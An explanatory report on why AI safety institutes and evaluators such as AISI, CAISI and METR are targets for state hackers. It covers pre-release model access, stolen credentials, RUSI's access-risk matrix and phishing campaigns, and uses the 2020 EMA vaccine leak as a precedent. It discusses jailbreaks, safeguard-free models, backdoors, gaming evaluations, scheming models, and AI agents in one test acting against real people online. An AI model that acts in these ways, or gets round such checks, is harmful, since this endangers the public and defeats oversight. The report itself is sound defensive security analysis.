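# AI safety institutes and independent evaluators as targets for state hackers

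## Who tests AI models before release, and what access they get

AI safety institutes and independent evaluators test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The institutes are government bodies, and the evaluators are companies and non-profit organisations. The few developers of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often let them use a model before the public can, which is usually called pre-release access.

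A testing organization needs access to an AI model that almost nobody else can use yet. For some tests, the developer reduces or removes the model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The tester may also need the developer's unpublished documents. Its results are sensitive because they show what the model can do and where the safeguards fail. All of this could interest state hackers, who work for a government or on its behalf, and they might find the tester easier to break into than the developer. Whether they would depends first on who the testers are and what developers give them.

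### Why developers let outsiders in

Developers test their own models, but a company with a release date has an interest in the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, sets out the case for outside testing. An independent tester has no such conflict of interest and brings methods the developer may not have thought of. A state tester can also draw on national security knowledge that companies lack. However, the institute considered the science of testing too young to certify any model as safe.

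In return, developers learn about flaws they can fix. Marta Granados Hernández, writing in August 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. American testers also identified security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, and the companies then described the improvements they had made.

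Developers have also made public promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview from the evaluator METR. The commitments include outside evaluation, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes. Reputation also gives developers a reason to accept outside testing. Microsoft justified its new agreements with the American and British institutes by citing the need to build trust in advanced AI, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

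### The testing bodies

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. AISI has evaluated more than 30 models and has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CEPA reports that when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release in 2026, AISI was the only organisation outside the United States with access to it.

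AISI's American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" after President Trump ordered federal agencies at the end of September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) listed it as a partner under the new name. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence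 (CAISSI)*, still lists an assessment that it published as CAISI, and NIST's list of announcements uses all three names.

The US Center is industry's main federal contact for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, mainly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A separate classified process has existed since June 2026. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the Center's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

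The European Union's AI Office is mainly a regulator, though it also tests models. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia also have institutes or equivalent bodies, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China set up theirs later. Most are less prominent than the British and American ones, but they matter here because institutes exchange material. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records a May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute to share research findings. The British and American institutes had already gone further in April 2024, when they agreed to share access to models and exchange staff. A developer that gives one of these governments access to a model may therefore have secrets held by both.

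Independent evaluators specialise in different dangers. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, California, is known for testing whether models can act and replicate on their own. Apollo Research, a London start-up, looks for deception and scheming, where a model pursues aims it hides from its users. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking abilities and has worked with AISI on how much computing such tests require. SecureBio, a non-profit, covers biology. No single evaluator covers all these dangers, so a developer that wants a thorough check has to give access to several, each with its own staff, computers and habits.

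### The course of a test

Testing starts with written agreements. The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit the companies to work with AISI, and AISI has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind. A developer and a tester can add a non-disclosure agreement and rules of engagement for a particular test. Before AISI connects to the model, it designs and reviews the experiments and drafts the form of the report, because there will be little time afterwards. It gives each developer and each test a code name, and only staff on named lists can see the details. At this point the tester's computers hold the contract, the test questions and the plan. The tester knows that the model exists and is nearly ready, but the developer still holds all other information about it.

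Next the developer issues credentials: a password, key or token that proves the tester's right to connect. The tester's software normally connects through an application programming interface (API), which lets it send requests to the model and receive answers. The model weights stay on the developer's servers. These are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copied them could run the model independently. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically and have only the permissions the job requires. Testers usually receive more than credentials. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for technical discussions with the developer's evaluation team and for the results of its internal tests. In September 2025, AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied non-public tools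 and details of their safeguards. The tester may therefore store confidential material about the developer's defences alongside the credentials for the model.

Tests range from automatic to very laborious. Software can put thousands of questions to a model and grade the answers. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model acts as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools to try to find a file hidden in a target computer system. Human experts also probe the model for weaknesses by hand, and some studies compare people helped by the model with people who have only internet search.

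For this work, AISI wants both the version of the model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Developers may also supply models with reduced or removed safeguards under the US Center's May 2026 agreements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that neither company sells, as Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported. Some of the AI agents in that test acted against real people and organisations online. AISI responded by tightening limits on internet access and adding real-time monitoring of its tests, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*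 (2026).

The tester accumulates secrets fastest during these weeks or days. Every prompt and answer can end up in its records, including the prompts that got past the safeguards. The developer's servers process the same traffic, so the developer could keep a copy and learn how the tests work. To prevent this, AISI asks developers for guarantees that they will not log its requests.

The tester then reports to the developer, ideally early enough for the developer to fix problems before release. The report is much more useful to steal than the raw records because the tester has already picked out what matters, and both organisations now have it. Some findings may never reach the developer in full. In 2024 the AI Security Institute was still working out how to tell companies about results that touch on national security.

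After testing a model, AISI publishes only part of its work. It published its evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week, warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. How much it withholds is less clear. CEPA credits AISI with publishing its methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing software. Two years earlier, the trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI would keep detailed results and methods private so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. Both accounts can be true if AISI shares the software but keeps some of the questions and answers private, which fits its stated wish to share results without revealing its full methodology.

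Finally, the temporary account expires, if the developer set it up that way. The tester then loses access to the unreleased model, though it may go on testing the public version. The transcripts, drafts and developer documents already on the tester's computers remain there until somebody deletes them.

### Three levels of access

Testers get different amounts of access to a model, information about it, and time to test it, and until recently the field had no common way to describe these differences. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed one that combines access and information into three levels, AL1 to AL3, and treats time separately. They match each level to one of the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet the AI Act.

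| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal, such as a list of the safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal values, or retrain the model on the tester's own data | Substantial, such as the design of the filters and the thresholds at which they act | A model with a significant jump in abilities | "State of the art" |
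| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internal workings, with the ability to alter them | Comprehensive, such as complete internal test reports and safety training data | A step change in abilities, or a release that hangs on the result | "More innovative" processes |

The labels are not a reliable scale of danger. Black-box access in this scheme can include the helpful-only model, the model's written reasoning and the ability to turn off its filters. Someone who stole a credential for that access would not get the weights or a view of the model's interior, but would get a model that does what it is told. White-box access need not involve handing over the weights, because a developer can offer it through an API or on its own premises.

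Charnock and colleagues find that developers often restrict outside testers to black-box access and give them limited information, which the testers frequently cannot verify. For example, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but did not show it those results. AISI gets more information than this. The safeguard details it received from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 look more like AL2 information, regardless of how deep its access to the models was. The typical tester thus works at or near AL1, and the best-connected government institute works somewhat above it.

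Testers with only black-box access can try just a small fraction of the prompts a model might receive. They can therefore miss a dangerous ability that examining the model's internals or retraining it would have exposed.

### Days instead of weeks

Under the EU Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In AISI's timetable, the lightest tier of testing, which is automated, takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The tier that includes full expert probing takes several weeks. A tester with one week can run its existing tests and will find the obvious problems, but it has little chance to design a new test or repeat one that went wrong.

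Conditions had not improved by July 2026, when testers described them to Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some had far less time than before, in certain cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single API connection with other testers and hit the developer's request limit before they could run a large evaluation. Bigger tests also needed more computing power than some could afford. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder hacking test built on software flaws that were not yet public. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

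Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, traced most of these problems to developers granting access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training, since a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any release. He may well be right about the danger from models, but testing during training would also give evaluators earlier, and probably longer, access to developers' secrets.

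### The legal footing in December 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI relies on goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. In its post of 12 October, AISI wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

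AISI's access to models depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the purpose was to secure US systems before partners received the models. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration reversed itself after 17 days, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI has no legal right to access, so if hackers stole a developer's secrets from it, the developer or Washington could end the arrangement immediately.

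In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. The White House completed the framework by early August, and participation is voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers may still find it hard to refuse, because the government has already restricted model releases. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described an administration that was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the year, the government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

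Signatories to the EU Code are expected to give outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time, but the Code doesn't specify what kind of access is appropriate. Signing is voluntary. The AI Act is firmer because Article 92 allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either directly or through independent experts it appoints.

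## What a state could gain by breaking into a testing body

A state that broke into a testing body would find access keys, test records, documents and emails. It would rarely find the model itself, because the weights normally stay on the developer's servers. A stolen key becomes useless once the developer cancels it, which takes moments, but the state could keep using what it learned from stolen documents.

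In August 2026, METR ranked the data it holds in much this way, using four categories (METR, 2026). The least sensitive is published material, followed by results from public models and the keys to use those models. The third category is anything that gives access to an unreleased model, to a model without safeguards, or to the hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The most sensitive is what developers tell METR about a model's design, training and release date, and about incidents inside the company.

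### Keys to models

A credential for an unreleased model lets a thief use the model but not copy it. The access ends when the key expires or the developer revokes it, so the harm depends on how soon somebody notices. Testers send requests in large, irregular bursts, so a thief's traffic can look like another experiment. This happened to METR in March 2026, when somebody stole a key to public models and used it for three weeks. The no-logging guarantee that AISI asks of developers could make detection harder, because it would also hide what a thief asked.

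Revoking the key does not recover the answers the thief has already collected. The thief could use them for distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts that OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models through automated queries. A tester's key is often poorly suited to this, because request limits already constrain testers, and large-scale copying would disrupt their work and probably expose the thief. Not every key has a limit, however, and the one stolen from METR had no spending cap. A thief would do better to ask the model for a few valuable things, such as unknown flaws in a particular piece of software.

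Early access to a model loses most of its value on release day, when anybody can pay to use it. But if the developer holds the model back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, AISI's access could be worth stealing for months.

A key to a model version with reduced safeguards also stays valuable after release, since the public gets only the guarded version. Hackers who use a public model have to disguise their requests or find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, and the developer may ban their account. A helpful-only model carries out the same requests without a disguise or jailbreak.

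Stealing a testing body's access to AI models would help state hackers much more now than it would have two years ago. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a suspected China-based group that asked ChatGPT about software flaws and had it debug code. OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that the group had gained nothing it could not have found in public sources. By August 2025, a criminal had used Anthropic's Claude to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations, according to Hurel and colleagues. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range AISI had built, a mock computer network for practising attacks. A developer could cut off a thief's access to such a model, but that would not undo the intrusions it had already helped with.

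### Findings and private tests

An intelligence service would read a tester's results to learn how capable a developer's next model is and which abilities are improving fastest. Hackers would also look for the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards, which they could try on the public version without stealing a key.

Such prompts work only until the developer fixes the weakness they exploit. OpenAI fixed the biological vulnerabilities that AISI found in GPT-5 before releasing it, so a list of them stolen on release day would have been of little practical use. Some weaknesses last longer because the developer has no good fix or because other companies' models share them. After a theft, the developer can make many of the stolen results worthless by repairing the model, but to do that in time, it needs the tester to notice and report the theft.

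Repairing the model does not fix the flaws that testing reveals in other people's systems. If AISI's unpublished records on Mythos show which kinds of infrastructure the model could break into and how, a state that stole them could use them to choose targets until the owners fixed the flaws. Owners of industrial equipment can take years to do so.

A state with its own AI companies could train a model on a tester's private questions to make the model look safer or more capable than it is. A state that had planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, would also want to know how the US Center searches for one. Hurel and colleagues note that the Center's mandate since 2025 includes checking adversaries' AI systems for backdoors.

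Some tests would themselves be useful to hackers. If a tester built a hacking test on unpublished software flaws, a thief who copied it could use those flaws in real attacks until the software's makers discovered and patched them.

A tester can replace a stolen test set, but this takes months of expert work. It might have needed to replace the set soon anyway. AISI's hardest cyber range lasted one round of testing, and METR (2026) says it eventually publishes much of its work on methods and tasks. METR also gives more of its staff access to this material than to information about unreleased models. That seems sensible for an ordinary test set, but a set built on live software flaws needs much tighter protection.

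### Documents, emails and weights

Developers' documents do the most lasting damage if stolen. A description of how a company trained its model could save a rival many months of failed experiments, and the company cannot change a method it has already used. Details of the safeguards stay useful for a little less time because the developer can redesign its filters, but the thief may use them before the redesign is finished. A release date is useful only until that day, but someone could use it to profit from trading shares or betting on a prediction market. METR warns its staff against forecasting on such markets about matters they may have inside knowledge of.

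A thief would find more of these documents at some testers than at others. A break-in at METR could not have exposed the internal results that OpenAI vouched for, because METR never saw them. AISI has received details of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which makes it a more valuable target.

Staff correspondence contains less technical detail, but it shows who works with whom, who trusts whom and what they say in private. METR treats even the name of the developer it is working with as a secret. Its researchers refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even when both people in a conversation know which one it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also lists calendar entries shown on meeting-room screens as an easy way to reveal secrets by mistake.

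A hacker with access to a tester's mailbox could get around many of these precautions by writing to a developer's engineers from the tester's account, in the middle of a real conversation, and asking for more access. Changing the password ends that, but the old messages remain useful for years to anyone planning another deception. Publishing them could also do harm, because evaluators depend on developers' goodwill. If a leaked email showed a researcher disparaging a company's safety work, the company might withdraw the evaluator's access.

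Model weights would be the most valuable thing a state could steal from a testing body, but few testers ever hold them. A thief who had the weights could retrain the model to drop its refusals and run it indefinitely, with no further risk of detection by the developer. Newer models would eventually make the stolen one obsolete, but it would still work. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. Hurel and colleagues describe how the whole model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak did not require state hacking, and Meta could not recover the copies.

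### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The fullest public attempt to rate these dangers is the Access–Risk Matrix from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Hurel and colleagues published it in May 2026, after holding three online workshops between October and December 2025 with evaluators, developers, security specialists and policy experts. The workshops covered the risks of outside testing, the risks of each type of access, and ways to reduce them. Including separate consultations, the project drew on 39 experts. Participants commented on drafts between workshops, and they and some additional specialists reviewed the paper early in 2026.

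The matrix is a grid with types of access down the side and risks across the top. Three of the risks involve taking or altering the model:

- **Model theft** means obtaining a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction** means learning enough about the training to build something similar.
- **Model manipulation** means changing the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor.

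A jailbreak is milder than manipulation because it leaves the model unchanged and its effect ends with the session. The list also includes accidental exposure, credential compromise, and access persistence, in which an intruder exploits access that an outsider still has after their permission ends. Hurel and colleagues treat an eighth heading, weaponisation, as a possible result of the other seven. They name state-sponsored hackers among the main threats under every heading except accidental exposure, which has no attacker.

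A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. "Medium" means the access helps the attacker but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash below means the risk does not apply.

| Risk | Sending queries | Evaluation data and results | Write access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | – | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – |
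| Model manipulation | – | Low | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Low | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High |

Write access, the ability to change a model's internal workings, ranks as the most dangerous type of access. An attacker with it could poison a model or remove its safety controls. For a state, the most ambitious use would be a hidden change that reached millions of users. A break-in at a tester probably would not achieve that, because testers normally change a copy made for the test, not the version the developer sells. The danger would be greater if a developer let outsiders work on the version it was preparing for release.

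Queries and evaluation results have the lowest overall ratings in the matrix. Most outside testers get little beyond black-box access, so a typical tester is on the safer side. However, the ratings for evaluation results look too low for state hacking, because raw records can contain prompts that have already defeated the safeguards, and a hacker could use those at once. The only "high" rating for evaluation results is for accidental exposure, and a foreign intelligence service could benefit as much from a careless leak as from a theft.

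Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than conclusive" and expect others to revise them. Some of the threats are hypothetical. They follow from how the models work, but no public case confirms them. The real cases in the paper mostly come from outside AI testing. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of access types, giving six in one place and seven in another, while the matrix has eight rows. The experts' judgement is still useful, particularly on which kinds of access deserve the most protection, but the ratings cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

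The project's scope is a bigger problem for judging government institutes. It covered only evaluation companies and independent researchers and excluded government regulators and law enforcement, so it leaves out the EU's AI Office and is a poor fit for AISI and the US Center. These bodies may hold classified or national security material, for which the matrix has no row.

Google supported the project, and Google DeepMind is one of the developers whose models outsiders test. A developer could use a long list of dangers as a reason to give testers less access. But Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and want a shared framework that would allow deeper access. Tlaie and Farrell reached similar conclusions about the dangers in an earlier paper, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025). They name model theft, manipulation and data theft as risks of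 remote testing, and single out nation-states as a serious threat. They also want testers to have more access, with better protection.

### What each state might want

China has the clearest motive for espionage because it has companies with the engineers and computing power needed to use a stolen training method. The US government already accuses people in China of taking what they can through ordinary accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo in April 2026 about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Kratsios wrote that actors based mostly in China were hiding behind proxy accounts and jailbreaking models to expose proprietary information. A tester's access key could give them a newer model with fewer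 safeguards, and the tester's documents could contain information they couldn't get by querying a model.

Russia, Iran and North Korea do not appear to have companies that could make much use of an American training method, so they would probably care more about models that can hack and about test results that show what to attack. The head of EquiStamp says Russia and North Korea already bid for unpublished software flaws. States that buy flaws one at a time would have an obvious interest in a model that finds them.

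North Korean hackers also steal money for their government, and access to models is worth money. The METR thief used about $600,000 worth of public models in three weeks, at the developer's prices. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reported in November that Chinese and North Korean hackers had used AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. A fake job offer could work well against evaluators' staff, whose skills are scarce and who presumably hear from real recruiters often.

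A state might also want to embarrass a developer or an institute by leaking private emails. Russia's military intelligence service did this to the Democratic Party in 2016. Fortune (2024) reported that US officials still considered Russia the leading foreign threat in online influence before the 2024 American election, and that they said Iran had tried to hack into the email systems of both presidential campaigns. Neither case involved AI testers, but they show that both states saw political value in other people's correspondence, and a tester's private doubts about a famous model would attract press coverage.

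A state could use emails stolen from a testing body to damage an AI company's reputation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a campaign, which OpenAI believes originated in China, against the company and the building of American data centres. It played on public worries about energy prices. OpenAI judged that the operators probably served the interests of the Chinese Communist Party but could not establish which institution they worked for. The campaign used invented posts rather than stolen material, and it attracted hardly any attention beyond its own accounts. Genuine emails from a testing body would have given the operators much stronger material.

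These judgments about which states would want which holdings are mostly inference. For Russia and Iran in particular, the evidence concerns elections and general hacking, and little of it is about AI.

### Known attempts against people who work on AI

In the earliest well-documented campaign against AI experts, in May 2024, hackers sent emails carrying SugarGh0st, a program that gives an outsider control of the victim's computer. *Security Brief*, from the American email security company Proofpoint, reported that the targets worked on AI in American universities, private companies and government. The emails went to fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to be directly connected to one leading American AI organisation.

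OpenAI later said that the group had targeted its staff. The hackers emailed both work and personal addresses, posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attaching a file that supposedly showed the errors. OpenAI's security systems stopped the messages before they reached any work inbox, and the company described the attempts as failures. The suspected link to China was based largely on the language of the operators and their tools. Proofpoint could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

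A newer campaign came closer to AI testing. In February 2026, hackers whom Proofpoint calls TA419 pretended to be a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military's use of Claude. From July they posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker, and invited people to join an AI advisory committee or contribute to a report. The hackers sent a link only after the target replied. It led to a fake sign-in page designed to capture both the password and the open session, so a second login check gave no protection. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes the campaign.

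This campaign was also small, targeting fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, according to Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026). Jones (2026) reported in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* that the hackers were apparently trying to learn about American AI strategy and regulation. Proofpoint considers TA419 aligned with China but did not link the campaign directly to the Chinese government, which denies conducting cyber espionage. Proofpoint also did not name the victims or say whether the hackers got into any accounts, so Otto's report does not establish whether the campaign worked.

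Proofpoint described the targets as people at think tanks, universities and law firms, and did not mention testing bodies. The same approach would also work well against testers. Staff at AISI or METR have good reason to answer a message from an Anthropic employee or a government adviser, and a request for their views on a model would look like ordinary work.

Besides deceiving staff, hackers could get into a tester by exploiting a system left open to the internet by mistake, recruiting an insider, or going through a supplier. Hurel and colleagues give an example of the supplier route from August 2025, when thieves stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records. They used the tokens to copy large amounts of those companies' data.

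As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state breaking into a testing body. The closest known case is the May 2026 campaign against METR, in which attackers probed its systems and tried to deceive its staff. The attackers seemed to want money and perhaps access to the most advanced models, and METR did not link them to any government.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that testers are safe. Spies try not to be noticed, and a victim that notices may prefer to say nothing. Hurel and colleagues point out that the field also has no comprehensive system for reporting such incidents publicly. METR published its account at the end of August, more than five months after the key theft began and nearly four months after the May campaign.

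## The 2020 attack on the European Medicines Agency

The closest well-documented precedent for a break-in at an AI testing body is the attack on the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the European Union. In late 2020, hackers broke into the agency and took confidential documents about the first COVID-19 vaccines. Some of the documents later appeared online. The EMA was an indirect target, meaning an organisation that hackers attack for the information it holds about others.

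### Why EMA held the vaccine files

A company that wants to sell a new vaccine throughout the EU has to show EMA that the vaccine is safe and effective and that the factory can make it consistently. In December 2020, the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were seeking a conditional marketing authorisation, which can allow a medicine to be sold in an emergency before the company has all the usual data. EMA stored their documents on its own server during the assessment, according to GRC World Forums.

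According to Marc Rogers, who founded a volunteer group to fight COVID-related hacking, such a submission covers how the vaccine works, how effective it is, its risks and known side effects, and any special handling instructions. Experts quoted in SHINE's *Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine data hacked* thought the documents could be extremely valuable to other countries and companies rushing to develop vaccines. EMA also had its staff's emails about the application, which later made up much of the leak.

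### From the first announcement to the leak

EMA announced on 9 December 2020 that it had suffered a cyberattack, and gave almost no details. In a joint statement that day, *Statement on EMA Cyberattack* (2020), Pfizer and BioNTech said EMA had just told them that somebody had accessed documents from their submission. They stressed that "no BioNTech or Pfizer systems have been breached in connection with this incident", which doesn't rule out a breach at another time. Still, they had lost documents without any known failure in their own security, and they depended on EMA to tell them.

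The next day Emer Cooke, the head of EMA, told a committee of the European Parliament that the attack had taken place "over the last couple of weeks", according to SecurityWeek. On 14 December Moderna, a competing vaccine developer, said the hackers had also accessed documents from its early discussions with EMA (Oakes, *Updated*, 2021).

EMA followed its announcement with six numbered updates. In the first, it confirmed that the intruders had accessed a limited number of documents belonging to other organisations. In the second, it said it had hired an outside security company and was adding protections. In the third, it said it had traced the breach to a single IT application, which it did not name, and had concluded that the intruders were mainly after data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines.

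These early updates all correctly stated that the vaccine reviews were on schedule. EMA had promised to finish its review of the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine by 29 December, and the vaccine received authorisation on 21 December.

On 12 January 2021, EMA reported in its fourth update that some of the stolen documents were on the internet. They had probably been there for two weeks. According to SecurityWeek's *EU Regulator*, the Italian security company Yarix found 33 megabytes of files on an underground forum under the title "Astonishing fraud! Evil Pfffizer! Fake vaccines!" and dated the first posting to 30 December. *The European Medicines Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks* (Patnaik and Hordijk, 2021) dates the files' appearance on two hacker forums, one of them Russian, to 13 January. That cannot have been the first posting, since EMA had announced the leak the day before.

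Somebody also sent the files to journalists and academics from anonymous email accounts. The medical journal The BMJ received them and reviewed them in *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021).

### What the leaked documents contained

The leak contained about 900 pages from the second half of November 2020, including emails between EMA's top managers, confidential reports by its scientists, and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech.

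The most sensitive technical material concerned manufacturing. The vaccine delivers instructions to the body's cells in molecules of messenger RNA (mRNA), which have to be intact to work properly. On 23 November, an EMA official wrote in an email that about 78% of the mRNA was intact in the batches Pfizer had used in clinical trials, but only about 55% in batches from the planned commercial process. Nobody yet knew why the figure had dropped, or whether the drop affected safety or effectiveness. EMA filed two "major objections" with Pfizer. Two days later, another email reported that the newest batches were back at 70–75%. EMA told The BMJ that Pfizer had supplied enough information to settle the matter before the authorisation.

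Other emails showed political pressure. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had said publicly on 19 November that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines could receive approval by the end of the year. An EMA official wrote the same day that a call with a European commissioner had been "rather tense" and "at times even a bit unpleasant". The official expected political trouble if EMA finished several weeks after the American and British regulators. The Commission denied interfering.

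All this was embarrassing, but it did not show that EMA had approved a bad vaccine. Its scientists had found a problem and made the company deal with it, which is their job. But most of the emails were written before the problem was solved, so they made the vaccine look worse than it was by the time the public read them.

In its fifth update, on 15 January, EMA said the intruders had manipulated some of the correspondence, before publishing it, "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines". Ten days later, it explained that the individual emails were authentic, but that the intruders had selected and combined data from different users, made screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added titles of their own. The agency feared that readers would mistake a normal scientific argument for evidence of fraud.

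EMA's handling of the leak did not help. On 15 January its spokesperson told Patnaik and Hordijk that the agency would not verify stolen documents, but later that day it confirmed that they included internal emails. Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative outlet, complained that EMA had cited the police investigation in refusing to show it any evidence of the manipulation. EMA was in a difficult position because confirming a mostly genuine leak gives the leak authority, while refusing to confirm it looks evasive.

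The leak seems to have done little damage to trust in vaccines, at least in the Netherlands. *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, a late-January analysis for the Dutch Ministry of Health, found that conspiracy theorists and people sceptical of the virus shared the story eagerly but hardly anybody else took notice. Dutch people's willingness to be vaccinated was rising. The analyst warned that it was too early to be sure, because the intruders had published only some of what they stole and could time another release for the approval of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which was due within days.

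### How the intruders got in, and who they were

EMA did not explain in its updates how the intruders got in or who they were. Almost everything known about either question comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

The first account, DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020), appeared within weeks. It reported that EMA discovered the break-in because a member of staff seemed to be logging in at unusual times. Hackers were using that person's account, and it was unclear how they had got past two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. A source told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that a foreign government was probably responsible. The intruders were reportedly also interested in the approval procedure and in the people working on vaccine research.

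In March 2021 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, citing sources close to the investigation, reported that China and Russia had broken into EMA separately. Reuters summarised the story in *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator* (2021). According to the report, Chinese spies got in first, in the first half of 2020, by hacking a German university and reaching EMA through its systems. Russian intelligence agents followed later that year by exploiting flaws in the two-step login, though Reuters did not describe the flaws. The Russian agents had access for more than a month, longer than Cooke had suggested in December, when the investigation was only beginning.

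The Russians were reportedly most interested in which countries would use the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine and how much they would buy. This would have been useful because Russia was trying to sell its own vaccine, Sputnik V, abroad at the time. Such information would also more likely be in officials' emails than in a scientific submission.

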